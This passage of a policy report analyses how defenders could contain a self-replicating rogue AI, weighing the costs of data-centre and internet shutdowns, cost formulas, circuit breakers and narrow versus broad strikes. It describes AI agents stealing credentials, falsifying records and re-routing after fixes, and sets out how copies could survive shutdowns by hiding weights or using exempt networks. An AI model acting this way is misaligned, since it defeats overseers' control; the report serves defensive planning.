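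Backup power sometimes fails. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main supply to one of Google's London data centres. A badly configured control system then failed to restore power properly, and customers had problems for about six hours. Haranas lists Royal Mail, HSBC, Lloyds, courts and hospitals among those affected. The outage also affected Revolut, a payments company with 1.3 million customers in Switzerland, according to Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026). Successfully cutting the power to a rogue AI in that building would have affected the same people.

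### How a deliberate cutoff differs from an accident

Officials can choose when a deliberate cutoff begins. The Microsoft outage came at the busiest time of the American working day, and the same interruption early on a Sunday would have delayed fewer court cases. Officials can also give people a warning, which CrowdStrike's customers didn't get, so that hospitals can print their patient lists and airlines can keep planes on the ground.

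Both advantages take time, and escalating early with overwhelming force is supposed to save time. A public warning would also reach the AI. Officials could quietly warn a few hospitals and utilities instead, but they would not have thought to warn the people running the pool in Brühl.

After an accident, engineers try to restore service as soon as possible, and customers move to other data centres in the meantime. AWS told its Gulf customers to move after the drone strikes. A rogue AI that had hijacked a customer's account could leave the same way. Defenders would therefore have to stop customers from moving or inspect everything they moved, and either would make the cutoff more damaging than an accidental outage of the same length.

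Defenders also can't safely end the cutoff until they have found every copy, including weights stored on disks. OpenAI's search of its own computers in July took ten days. If the AWS region in Virginia were switched off for a search of the same length, US companies would lose between $8 billion and $11 billion, at the hourly cost implied by Parametrix's estimate for October 2025. That is close to the $10 billion that the earlier calculations assumed for a broad cutoff, but it covers only one region of one cloud company and leaves out customers outside the United States.

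The actual cost might not rise in proportion to the length of the shutdown. Some businesses would find ways to work without the region after a day or two, while others would run out of money to pay their staff. Defenders could reduce the cost by searching one building at a time and reconnecting each as they cleared it, if the AI could not move back into a searched building.

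## What have internet shutdowns cost, and what did they leave running?

Defenders could also leave the computers running and cut the internet between them. Copies of a rogue AI on different networks would then have trouble reaching new machines, or each other. Governments have more experience with this kind of broad cutoff than with any other, having shut down the internet hundreds of times, usually to control protests, news or cheating in exams. A government can often disconnect most of its people within hours, but this does them great harm, and many of the computers that would be useful to a rogue AI may stay online.

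### How a government disconnects a country

The internet consists of many networks owned by phone companies, cloud companies, universities and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If a network withdraws these announcements, known as routes, other networks have no path for sending traffic to it. Its computers keep running, but nobody outside the network can reach them.

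Officials usually shut down the internet by ordering the companies that carry the traffic to disconnect, and the companies' licences generally oblige them to obey. Officials can also have phone companies turn off mobile data but leave fixed lines working, which keeps many offices online. Iran did this at night for about two weeks in 2022, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) by IODA, a project that measures internet outages around the world.

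Filtering is more selective. The routes stay in place, but equipment inspects the traffic and lets through only approved users or services, which is called whitelisting. Governments can also slow connections until they are nearly useless. In 2025 Russia let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of data from many Western websites, according to Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*.

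Shutting down the internet is easier where few companies carry the traffic. In 2012 the monitoring company Renesys counted 61 countries and territories where only one or two companies connected users to the outside world, and 32, including the United States, where more than 40 did. A minister in one of the 61 may need to call only one or two companies. US officials would have to instruct dozens, and their clearest legal power to close wired networks applies only after the President proclaims a war or the threat of one.

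The next table lists the main shutdowns discussed here.

| Shutdown | Length | Main method | People affected | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 28 to February 2, 2011 | 5 days | Companies withdrew routes | Nearly all internet users | $90 million |
| Kashmir, from August 4, 2019 | 7 months, then 11 months of slow mobile data | Companies stopped phone and internet service | About 7 million | $2.4 billion in 4 months, including the effects of a curfew |
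| Afghanistan, September 29 to October 1, 2025 | 2 days | Authorities cut the fibre-optic network | More than 40 million | No reliable estimate |
| Iran, June 2025 | 4 days | Filtering | Most internet users | No reliable estimate |
| Iran, from January 8, 2026 | Nearly 20 days | Filtering and disconnection | About 92 million | No reliable estimate |
| Iran, February 28 to May 26, 2026 | 88 days | Filtering | Most internet users | $40 million a day |

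### Egypt, 2011

Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's internet companies withdrew about 3,500 routes. The companies acted a few minutes apart, which suggested to Renesys that somebody was phoning them one at a time. Mobile companies also suspended calls in many areas for about a day. It was one of the deadliest days of the protests, and people in those areas could not call an ambulance by mobile phone.

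*Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016) notes that hospitals and factories lost access to online information. The effect on payments is harder to judge because the authorities had closed the banks that week over the unrest.

One internet provider, Noor, stayed online for three more days, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange. Landlines also kept working, and some Egyptians used old modems to dial internet providers abroad. Mubarak resigned nine days after service returned, so the shutdown did not save his government.

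### Kashmir, 2019 to 2021

India's government cut off the internet, landlines and mobile calls in the Kashmir valley on the night of August 4, 2019, hours before it revoked the region's autonomy. Landlines returned over the following weeks, and many mobile phones could make calls again from mid-October.

Doctors told reporters that at least a dozen patients had died because they could not call an ambulance or reach a hospital in time. The shutdown also cut off a WhatsApp group that local doctors had been using to get specialists' advice on heart attack patients. Government hospitals got the internet back only at the end of December. Until then, people who urgently needed to get online could queue at a few government terminals or take a train out of the valley to an internet café.

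In January 2020 the government restored slow mobile data, but only for 301 approved websites. It dropped the list in March but kept the speed limit until February 2021. When Covid arrived, a surgeon in Srinagar complained that a 24-megabyte guide to intensive care had not finished downloading after an hour.

The local chamber of commerce estimated that the region lost about $2.4 billion in the first four months. A curfew and strikes also kept businesses closed, so the shutdown caused only part of that loss.

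Even a small shutdown can affect a hospital. West describes how, in March 2015, Pakistan turned off mobile service within five kilometres of a military parade near Islamabad. The area included a major hospital and an airport.

### Afghanistan, 2025

In September 2025 the Taliban began cutting fibre-optic internet in some provinces, saying they wanted to prevent immorality. On September 29 all of Afghanistan went offline. Mobile phones largely stopped working too, because the phone networks sent their calls over the same cables.

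Airlines cancelled flights at Kabul, and banks and customs offices could not work normally. United Nations staff, still helping survivors of an earthquake that had killed more than 2,000 people a month before, had to rely on radio and a few satellite links. Girls whom the Taliban had banned from secondary school lost their online lessons. Service returned after about two days.

Whoever planned the Afghan shutdown may not have realised how many other services depended on the cables.

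### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's shutdowns have become more selective. In November 2019, companies mainly withdrew routes, as they had in Egypt. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, IODA found that most routes stayed in place while filtering cut people off. Within a day, the authorities began letting approved services through.

The shutdown of January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests, was cruder. People had only limited access to phone calls and text messages, according to *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026). The shutdown also disabled the SIM cards of people who were supposed to keep their access, and the National Information Network, a domestic internet Iran built to work without the outside world. IODA cites another monitoring group's view that the authorities had acted in a rush.

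Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) dates the near-complete blackout to January 8 to 17. Approved services returned first, and wider access began to recover about nine days later. Meanwhile, security forces were killing protesters. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that 7,002 killings had been confirmed by February 12 and argues that the authorities used the shutdown to hide them.

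The longest shutdown began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It lasted 88 days, and access returned only gradually afterwards, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026). This time the domestic network was available, so people could still use some local services. In April the government introduced "Internet Pro", which gave selected officials and businesses unfiltered access to the global internet. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that online shops still collapsed and that about 10 million people depended on the digital economy for a living.

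Some foreign connections survived throughout the shutdown. IPinfo, a company that maps internet addresses, found that state infrastructure, universities and certain commercial cloud providers stayed connected best. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes networks of approved accounts that kept posting the government's views on X. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity recovered from about 20% of its usual level to more than 75% by the end of the shutdown, but we cannot tell from the data whether ordinary households could reach their accounts.

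Satellite terminals are another way round a shutdown, since they don't use a country's own cables. Governments have started to target them. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 cuts to satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister said that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the government would have to cut the country's electricity to get people offline (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Cutting the power would take most households offline, but a data centre with generators and a satellite terminal could stay online for days.

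### Where the cost figures come from

Many published figures come from a calculator called COST, run by the monitoring group NetBlocks. NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* page says that it produces "rough estimates". One of its two main methods is West's, which the think tank Brookings published. For a national shutdown, West's formula amounts to

cost = GDP × (days / 365) × digital share × 2.54

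GDP is the country's yearly output, and the digital share is the part that comes from the internet economy. The multiplier of 2.54 covers the direct loss plus 1.54 times that loss for knock-on effects on other businesses.

West works through the case of a week without the internet in the United States. Output was $18.4 trillion a year at the time, and the digital share was about 6%. The direct loss comes to

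$18.4 trillion × 7/365 × 0.06 ≈ $21 billion

and the total to about $54 billion. With today's output of roughly $30 trillion and the same digital share, the total would be about $88 billion.

West acknowledges that the formula leaves out lost tax revenue, damage to investors' confidence and many losses of productivity. It also puts no value on a death or a missed ambulance. It assigns the same cost to every day of a shutdown, although a shop may be able to wait a day for a delivery but not a month.

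Other features of the formula probably make its result too high. Customers who can't buy something online may buy it in a shop, or online a week later, but the formula counts the whole sale as lost. The 1.54 comes from an estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere, but the people in those other jobs probably wouldn't all stop producing during a shutdown. Some of them may also work for suppliers whose output is already part of the digital share, so the formula may count the same loss twice. Under the formula, a year-long shutdown would reduce United States output by about 15% because of a sector that produces 6%.

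The digital share of the economy is uncertain. West took figures of 5.6% for India and 12.4% for the United Kingdom from a consultancy's projections. NetBlocks raises these older figures by 10% a year for the largest economies, to allow for growth. If the increases compound for ten years, the share and the estimated cost become 2.6 times as large, even if no one has measured the economy again.

The Internet Society (2025) uses a different method for its calculator, NetLoss. Countries often shut down the internet when they are already in trouble, so comparing output before and after would count damage from riots or war as damage from the shutdown. NetLoss first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates the relationship between the predicted shutdowns and economic output. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely through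 their effect on shutdowns, which is a strong assumption.

In the Internet Society's worked example for NetLoss, a ten-day total shutdown of India in 2021 costs $83 million. West's formula gives about $40 billion for the same economic output and shutdown length, nearly 500 times as much. Part of the gap comes from an odd step in NetLoss. It multiplies the loss by 35%, the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional, even though the example already assumes a total shutdown. Without that step the loss is $237 million, still far below West's figure.

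NetLoss's estimates may also be too low because most of the shutdowns they are based on were short. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* reports that 70.8% lasted a day or less. If the figure from the Indian example held for the United States, a week without the internet would cost less than $500 million, even without the 35% step. That is hard to believe, since US companies lost at least that much directly when one AWS region failed for about 14 hours in October 2025.

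The methods also give different estimates for Iran. If its economy produces about $400 billion a year, West's formula gives around $136 million a day, using the 4.9% average digital share for developing countries. Under an older rule in Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, a country with medium connectivity loses 1% of its daily output, which would be $11 million. The $40 million a day in the table is an estimate by the fact-checking site FactNameh and implies about $3.5 billion for all 88 days.

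Any method that measures harm by lost output makes shutdowns in poor countries look less harmful. By the Global Network Initiative's figure, a country with low connectivity loses 0.4% of its daily output for each day offline. Afghanistan produces about $17 billion a year, so its two days offline would have cost less than $400,000. That estimate leaves out the harm to earthquake survivors whose aid was delayed.

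Yearly totals also vary by source. For 2025, Rosson and Anthonio, writing for the campaign group Access Now, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries. Top10VPN, a site that reviews tools for getting round blocks, counted 212 in 28 countries and used COST to estimate that they cost $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion in Russia. The Internet Society recorded 916 shutdowns from 2019 to 2025, or about 131 a year.

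The counts differ mainly because the groups define a shutdown differently. Top10VPN includes only major shutdowns and combines similar ones that happen at the same time, while one Russian group counted more than 600 local incidents in the summer of 2025 alone. Top10VPN does count different types of restrictions separately when they overlap, such as a mobile blackout and a block on social media over fixed lines. This suits a measure of hours of disruption, but it could count some of the same lost business twice.

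This range is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to cut off the internet to stop an AI. The earlier calculations used an assumed cost of $10 billion for a broad cutoff, which gave an action threshold of 2%. At $88 billion the threshold would be about 18%, and at $500 million it would be 0.1%.

### Could one government shut down the whole internet?

A national shutdown would leave copies of the AI in other countries online, so some people have suggested shutting down the internet everywhere. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice. Vermeer considers only an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the government.

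One approach would be to repeat Egypt's shutdown worldwide. A few very large companies, called Tier 1 providers, own the main long-distance networks. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies simultaneously, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect the sudden change and might automatically reverse it.

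Attacking the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into the numerical addresses that computers use, looks easier. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries.

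Shutting down the root servers would take time to have an effect, because other computers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. By then, a population of AI copies that doubled daily would have doubled again. An AI could also avoid the problem by saving in advance the numerical addresses it needed. People would suffer far more, because hardly anyone knows the numerical addresses of the services they use, such as their bank.

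The most thorough approach would be to disconnect cables. The world has more than 1,000 active internet exchange points, the buildings where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But large technology companies have private links that bypass the exchanges, and satellites would still work. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough.

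One of Vermeer's other two options is to set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, which could provoke a nuclear war. The other is to release specialised AI programs to crowd out or delete the rogue one, but those programs could also get out of control.

Vermeer assumes that the United States acts alone, which makes its task very hard. If most governments agreed, each could order its own companies to disconnect, as Egypt and Iran did. But the countries where this is easiest tend to have few data centres that could run a large model. The United States has more of the necessary chips than any other country and is one of the hardest to disconnect. China is an exception because it has a lot of computing power and only a few state-owned companies carry its international traffic. It kept its Xinjiang region almost entirely offline for ten months from July 2009.

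### What an AI could still do during a shutdown

An internet shutdown disconnects computers but leaves them running. In the invented case of 64 copies, each copy could continue any work on its own hardware that didn't need an internet connection. A copy inside a utility's control network, for example, could still interfere with the equipment there.

Copies at the same cloud company might still be able to communicate with each other. Large providers connect their data centres with private cables, which would keep working after the company withdrew its public routes. The 20 copies at the American company could keep spreading to any of its machines they could rent or break into, at roughly 13 minutes per transfer. The provider could cut its private links too, but that would stop many customers' systems from working at all.

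Governments have kept domestic networks running during internet shutdowns to limit the damage to their own economies. A shutdown like this in the United States would cut off the AI's American copies from those in Germany and China, but the American copies could still spread within the country.

The people who planned these shutdowns wanted to stop crowds from organising and news from getting out, and they could succeed without disconnecting everyone. Most people will not buy a smuggled satellite terminal or try hundreds of addresses to find one that works. A program can keep trying all day. In Iran, about 3% of the connections that IODA tests kept responding during the 2026 shutdowns. Some of those responses may be quirks of the measurement. But if each of the 64 copies had an independent 3% chance of staying online, the chance that at least one would do so is

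1 − 0.97^64 ≈ 86%

The real chance could be higher, because the copies would not be spread at random. The networks that stayed connected in Iran included universities and cloud companies, and the invented copies run at three cloud companies and a British university, among other places. An American or European government would also want to exempt hospitals, banks and power companies. Each exemption reduces the harm to people but may leave a copy connected. An AI that had prepared for a shutdown would probably have tried to get into networks it expected the government to spare.

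The connections left running may be too slow for replication. At the speed the surgeon in Srinagar reported, copying the 1,000-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take almost five years. A satellite terminal that uploads at 20 megabits a second would take four to five days. Slowing every connection, as India did, might hold back a large model nearly as well as a blackout, while letting people send messages and make calls.

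But this would not stop copies from coordinating. A password or a description of a new hacking technique takes a few kilobytes at most, and in the July attack on Hugging Face, agents' discoveries spread quickly through a simple message board. An AI could also divide its weights among many slow connections, and using 1,000 of them would cut the transfer time from five years to less than two days. A human accomplice could also carry the weights on a pocket-sized disk.

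None of the four places had an economy as dependent on the internet as that of the United States or Germany. When Afghanistan went offline for two days, many people there still paid for most things in cash. In a country where shops, payrolls and pharmacies all rely on the internet, a shutdown of the same length could do much more damage, and there is no precedent for estimating how much.

### When service returns

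Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies, which double daily, and a perfect shutdown stops them from spreading for ten days. If nobody removes any copies in that time, there will be 2,000 copies one day after service returns, and the shutdown will only have delayed the AI's growth by ten days. If responders remove 90% of the copies during the shutdown, the remaining 100 will take a little over three days to get back to 1,000.

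A search for busy machines would also miss stored weights, which use no electricity and send no traffic. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could start up again once the authorities relaxed their measures. Copies that had kept running offline could be worse, since they would have had ten days to study their surroundings and prepare.

As with data centres, defenders could reconnect each network once they had searched it, much as Iran's government restored approved services first in January. But defenders would have to show that a network held no copies of the AI, while Iran only had to decide whom it trusted. Public pressure to restore service would grow every day, and officials could not easily explain the delay to people who were offline.

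The search would also be slower without the internet. Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate removing the AI without the network they had just shut down. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack by comparing stolen credentials, which is quick only when two companies can reach each other. Security firms send out fixes online, and investigators use remote access to clean infected machines. In 2021, police removed Emotet by sending a file to the infected computers, and the file could not have reached any that were offline.

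## What can be arranged beforehand to make an early response fast and narrow?

Before an emergency, responders can work out much of what they will need to know about whom to call, what the law allows and which computers to disconnect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand, and argues that people should be able to agree on building one even if they disagree about using it. Most preparations for stopping a single rogue AI are more modest, because the job is smaller.

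### Alarms with authority to stop a run

An alert is of little use if nobody knows who may act on it. OpenAI found this in June, when its on-call staff traced a warning to a hacking test and let the test continue. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

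OpenAI says in its technical report that it is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The list includes agents coordinating across separate runs and agents getting round another company's security. OpenAI is also planting decoys that only an intruder would touch. The 30-minute rule for pausing flagged activity still depends on somebody answering the page, so OpenAI is working on a way to end test runs automatically if nobody does. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

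These changes shorten the delay before detection and settle who has authority inside the company. The wider safety work has delayed training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

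The new rules may also be too slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI developer. One resulting requirement is that people must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI can carry it out. If they can't, the developer should slow the AI down or hold its outputs in a queue until the checks catch up.

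At OpenAI, up to an hour may pass between a worrying sign and a pause, including the time allowed for notifying staff. On July 11, agents posted a Hugging Face server's credentials for other agents to use 26 minutes after first reading the server's secrets. A one-hour response would have come too late to prevent the posting, but more than ten hours before the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. Slowing every agent down would give staff more time but would make all the agents less useful.

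Carlucci and colleagues also found that developers' published safety frameworks name someone with the authority to approve a model's early use inside the company, but no one with the authority to restrict it afterwards. They worked from public documents, so companies may have appointed such a person privately. Even a correct order to stop can fail, for example if the program has moved to another machine or started other programs that keep running without it.

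### Agreed triggers

People who have agreed beforehand on what counts as an emergency don't have to argue about it while the AI is copying itself. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write and regularly practise escalation protocols, and to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to consider compulsory incident reports and to protect employees who raise concerns. These recommendations are sensible, but they leave open how much evidence should trigger each response.

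Some existing triggers depend on what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in which the developer adds safeguards and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line" in an area such as hacking or loss of control. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

Tests like these could tighten security before an escape. After an escape, responders would need triggers based on events, such as a developer's weights turning up on hardware that the developer does not recognise. But any trigger fixed in advance may fit the next incident badly.

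### Circuit breakers and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss of control because they call for different responses. In an accident, no system is trying to escape. For example, AI agents might compete for electricity faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the agents from each other stops the competition, so a circuit breaker is often enough. An adversarial AI adapts to each measure and may wait for it to end, so officials have to authorise each step deliberately and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

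Gruetzemacher sorts the responses into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Reach | Circuit breakers for an accident | Authorised steps against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve the next action | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI programs against the rogue one |
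| 1 | Significant parts of critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing | Splitting up or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure at borders | Shutting down power and production |

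The step up from Class 0 may be large. Gruetzemacher thinks few incidents would require shutting down just two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread much further.

The July attack has features of both categories. The agents began cooperating without anyone planning it, which is one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident. But some of them falsified records and found new routes after OpenAI closed the old ones, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap and leaves how to tell them apart during an incident to later work. If responders mistook an adversary for an accident, they might reset the breaker and let it back in. To reduce this risk, Gruetzemacher proposes restarting systems in a "safe mode" until checks are complete.

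### What stock markets and reactors can teach

Stock exchanges and nuclear power stations have used automatic interruptions for decades.

| | US stock market halt | Emergency reactor shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A reading such as power, pressure or coolant level crosses a set limit |
| Who resets it | The exchanges, after 15 minutes for the two smaller falls or on the next trading day for the largest | The operators, after finding the cause |
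| What a false trip costs | Delayed trades, and possibly some panic | About $1.2 million a day in lost electricity for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, at $50 per megawatt-hour |

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, gives the three percentages. A notice from the SEC, the US markets regulator, gives the 15-minute limit.

A trigger can become too sensitive without anyone changing it. According to an SEC order, the first market-wide halts, introduced in 1988 after the previous year's crash, stopped trading for an hour when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By 1998 the exchanges had raised the trigger to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that this was only about 4%. The exchanges then raised the trigger to about 900 points because of concern, described in the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*,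 that the halts came too soon and might cause panic selling. A trigger based on the number of AI agents or the amount of traffic they produce could become outdated even faster, because normal use is growing quickly.

Trading halts seem to work reasonably well when they are rare. Trading stopped on four days in March 2020, and the exchanges reviewed those events in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Research by the WFE, an association of exchanges, found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Traders also tended to hold back just before a halt rather than rush to sell.

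In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power failure drops the rods and stops the reaction. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to fail safe in the same way, leaving systems disconnected if the breaker itself is compromised. But a stopped reactor isn't safe straight away, because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake, but three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. Similarly, responders who stop an AI's running copies still have to deal with its stored weights.

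### Why automatic triggers rarely suit critical infrastructure

Exchanges and power stations can tolerate an occasional false trip, but a false Class 2 shutdown could kill many people, so Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 shutdowns.

Engineers can make false trips much rarer by requiring several sensors to agree. In the earlier invented case, defenders monitored 1,000 sites, and a detector gave a false alarm once in 1,000 site-days. If each site had four such detectors with independent errors, and three had to agree, a false trip would occur about once in 700 years across all the sites.

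But some faults affect every detector at once. If one in 1,000 of each detector's false alarms had a cause common to all four, such as test data in a shared system, there would be a false trip about every three years, as often as the real emergencies in the example. Few governments would accept an accidental national blackout that often. In 1979, officers avoided a similar mistake by checking the missile warning against the original sensors.

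Gruetzemacher suggests that operators might still need standing instructions to shut down if they cannot reach anyone in authority. Such instructions would be risky because an ordinary communications failure could set off a shutdown, or an AI could trigger one deliberately.

### Temporary holds and orders drafted in advance

A temporary hold stops an account, a data centre or a whole region for a fixed time and lapses unless somebody confirms the threat. US federal courts already use this idea for restraining orders issued without notice to the other side, which expire within 14 days unless the judge extends them or the other side agrees to a longer period.

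A hold makes false alarms cheaper. Take the earlier broad cutoff, which cost $10 billion and prevented half of a $1 trillion loss. Suppose it lasts ten days and the first day costs $1 billion. If defenders can check the alarm within that day, a false alarm costs them $1 billion, and they pay the full $10 billion only when the threat is real. In billions of dollars, the hold is worthwhile when

500p > 1 × (1 − p) + 10p

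which means that p, the probability of a real threat, must be above about 0.2%. The original action threshold was 2%. A single alarm in that example was only 0.1% likely to be real, so it would still not justify the hold. Defenders could hold something smaller, such as one data centre.

The calculation assumes that the check is reliable and that service returns when the hold ends. If the AI hides well enough to pass the check, the hold lapses and the AI can carry on. Service may also be slow to return. Nearly two weeks after the Daejeon fire, hundreds of undamaged government systems were still down.

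Lawyers could also save time by drafting court applications and government orders in advance, leaving only the evidence and the building's address to be added. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found that the federal AI Action Plan left open questions about legal authorities. Writing the drafts would show officials which powers they lack while Congress still had time to grant them. The work would mainly take lawyers' time, but officials might use a convenient draft in a situation it doesn't suit.

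### Contact lists and records of ownership

Suppose again that a rogue AI has 64 copies, 60 of them at three cloud companies. Those companies could do the most damage by suspending its accounts within the same hour, but they can't do that if each first has to find out whom to call at the others. A useful contact list would name people who are on duty around the clock and can suspend an account themselves. The companies would also need a phone line that works without the internet and a way to verify callers, since someone could use AI to imitate a voice and get an innocent customer cut off.

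Such a list would also reduce the need for governments to agree first. Chatham House points out that international institutions can activate their own protocols without waiting for states to agree. It suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to financial shocks caused by AI. A Chinese cloud company might be more likely to trust a warning that came through a technical channel it already used than a sudden call from Washington.

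Records linking each agent to an owner would speed up attribution. Websites and cloud companies could require agents to present an identifier that a registry ties to a verified person or company. A rogue copy would probably discard its identifier or steal another, but if all legitimate agents carried one, a missing identifier would be suspicious. The requirement would reduce privacy for everyone who uses an agent. A stolen identifier could also point responders to the wrong owner, and agents in July collected stolen credentials easily.

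Governments could keep similar records for hardware. Barnett and colleagues judge that tracking shipments of AI chips faces no technological hurdles, while chips that securely report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Responders could use shipment records to identify which buildings could run a large model, but not which ones were running the rogue AI.

### Infrastructure that can bear a cutoff

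Officials will be more willing to order a cutoff if they know that people can get through it safely. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing supplies of food, medicines and power for a shutdown. Under the threshold formula, if preparation halves the harm from a cutoff, defenders can order it at half the probability that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher also argues that these preparations could deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making the threat of a shutdown more credible. That seems possible, but nobody has tested it.

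Unlike most of the other preparations, these would be useful even if no AI ever escaped, because storms and faulty software updates also cause outages. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents of many kinds may become a persistent problem and argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. But hospitals and shops would have to pay a lot for spare supplies and systems that they rarely used.

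Some kinds of resilience, such as backup generators in a building where a copy is running, would also help the AI. Gruetzemacher suggests giving large power systems a physical off switch that hacking can't bypass, and requiring more than one person to approve the restart. Data centres could have the same controls on their backup power.

### Three strategies compared

Defenders can use these preparations for a broad early cutoff, a narrow early strike on known copies, or graduated escalation.

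| Limit | Broad and early | Narrow and early | Graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | Stops copies that nobody has located, if they are in the area cut off | Misses copies that nobody has located | Misses them at first, and gives them more time to multiply |
| Attribution | A rough location is enough | Needs the exact accounts or machines | Allows investigation between steps |
| False alarms | Needs strong evidence | One alarm may be enough | Needs little evidence for the first steps |
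| Authority | Depends on doubtful or untested powers | Companies can often act under their own contracts | Contracts are enough at first, but not for the later steps |
| Many providers and countries | Needs several governments to agree | Needs many companies to act together | Gives copies time to move to whoever acts last |
| Collateral damage | Large | Small, if the accounts are the right ones | Small at first, large if the milder steps fail |
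| Adaptation | Leaves fewest copies to adapt | Warns the copies it misses | Gives copies several chances to learn |

The main advantage of a broad cutoff is that it needs less precise information, so better ownership records and contact lists would let responders replace some broad cutoffs with narrow strikes.

### Does a narrow strike keep the element of surprise?

A narrow strike can keep the element of surprise if it hits every copy at once, but not if it closes a single route. OpenAI's repair of its package store on July 5 and 6 did little harm to outsiders, but it failed. The agents were back on the internet within two days, now leaving their messages in folder names instead of in files. Suspending the research model would also have harmed hardly any outsiders, and it would have left no copies running to adapt.

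Defenders usually won't know where every copy is. Suppose they can locate 48 of 64 copies, while a broad cutoff would stop 60. A narrow strike on the located copies leaves 16, and the broad cutoff leaves four, which would need two doublings to reach 16. How much this difference matters depends on what the surviving copies can do. The next table shows the chance that at least one survivor finds a lasting hiding place, if each tries independently.

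| Chance for each surviving copy | After the narrow strike (16 left) | After the broad cutoff (4 left) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | 81% | 34% |

The narrow strike achieves most of what the broad cutoff would against a weak AI, with a small fraction of the disruption. Against a capable AI, the broad cutoff works considerably better but still fails about a third of the time. Both strategies do worse if surviving copies can share a hiding method, as agents shared discoveries in July.

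Delaying the strike to quietly look for more copies leaves fewer survivors only if the unlocated share falls by more than half in each doubling time. If defenders cannot locate 16 of 64 copies today, they would need to have fewer than 16 of 128 unlocated after one doubling. Few investigations go that fast, so when copies multiply quickly, it is usually better to strike the known ones immediately. If more copies then appear elsewhere, they are strong evidence that the alarm was real, which makes a broad cutoff easier to justify.

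### Abuse, provocation and leaked plans

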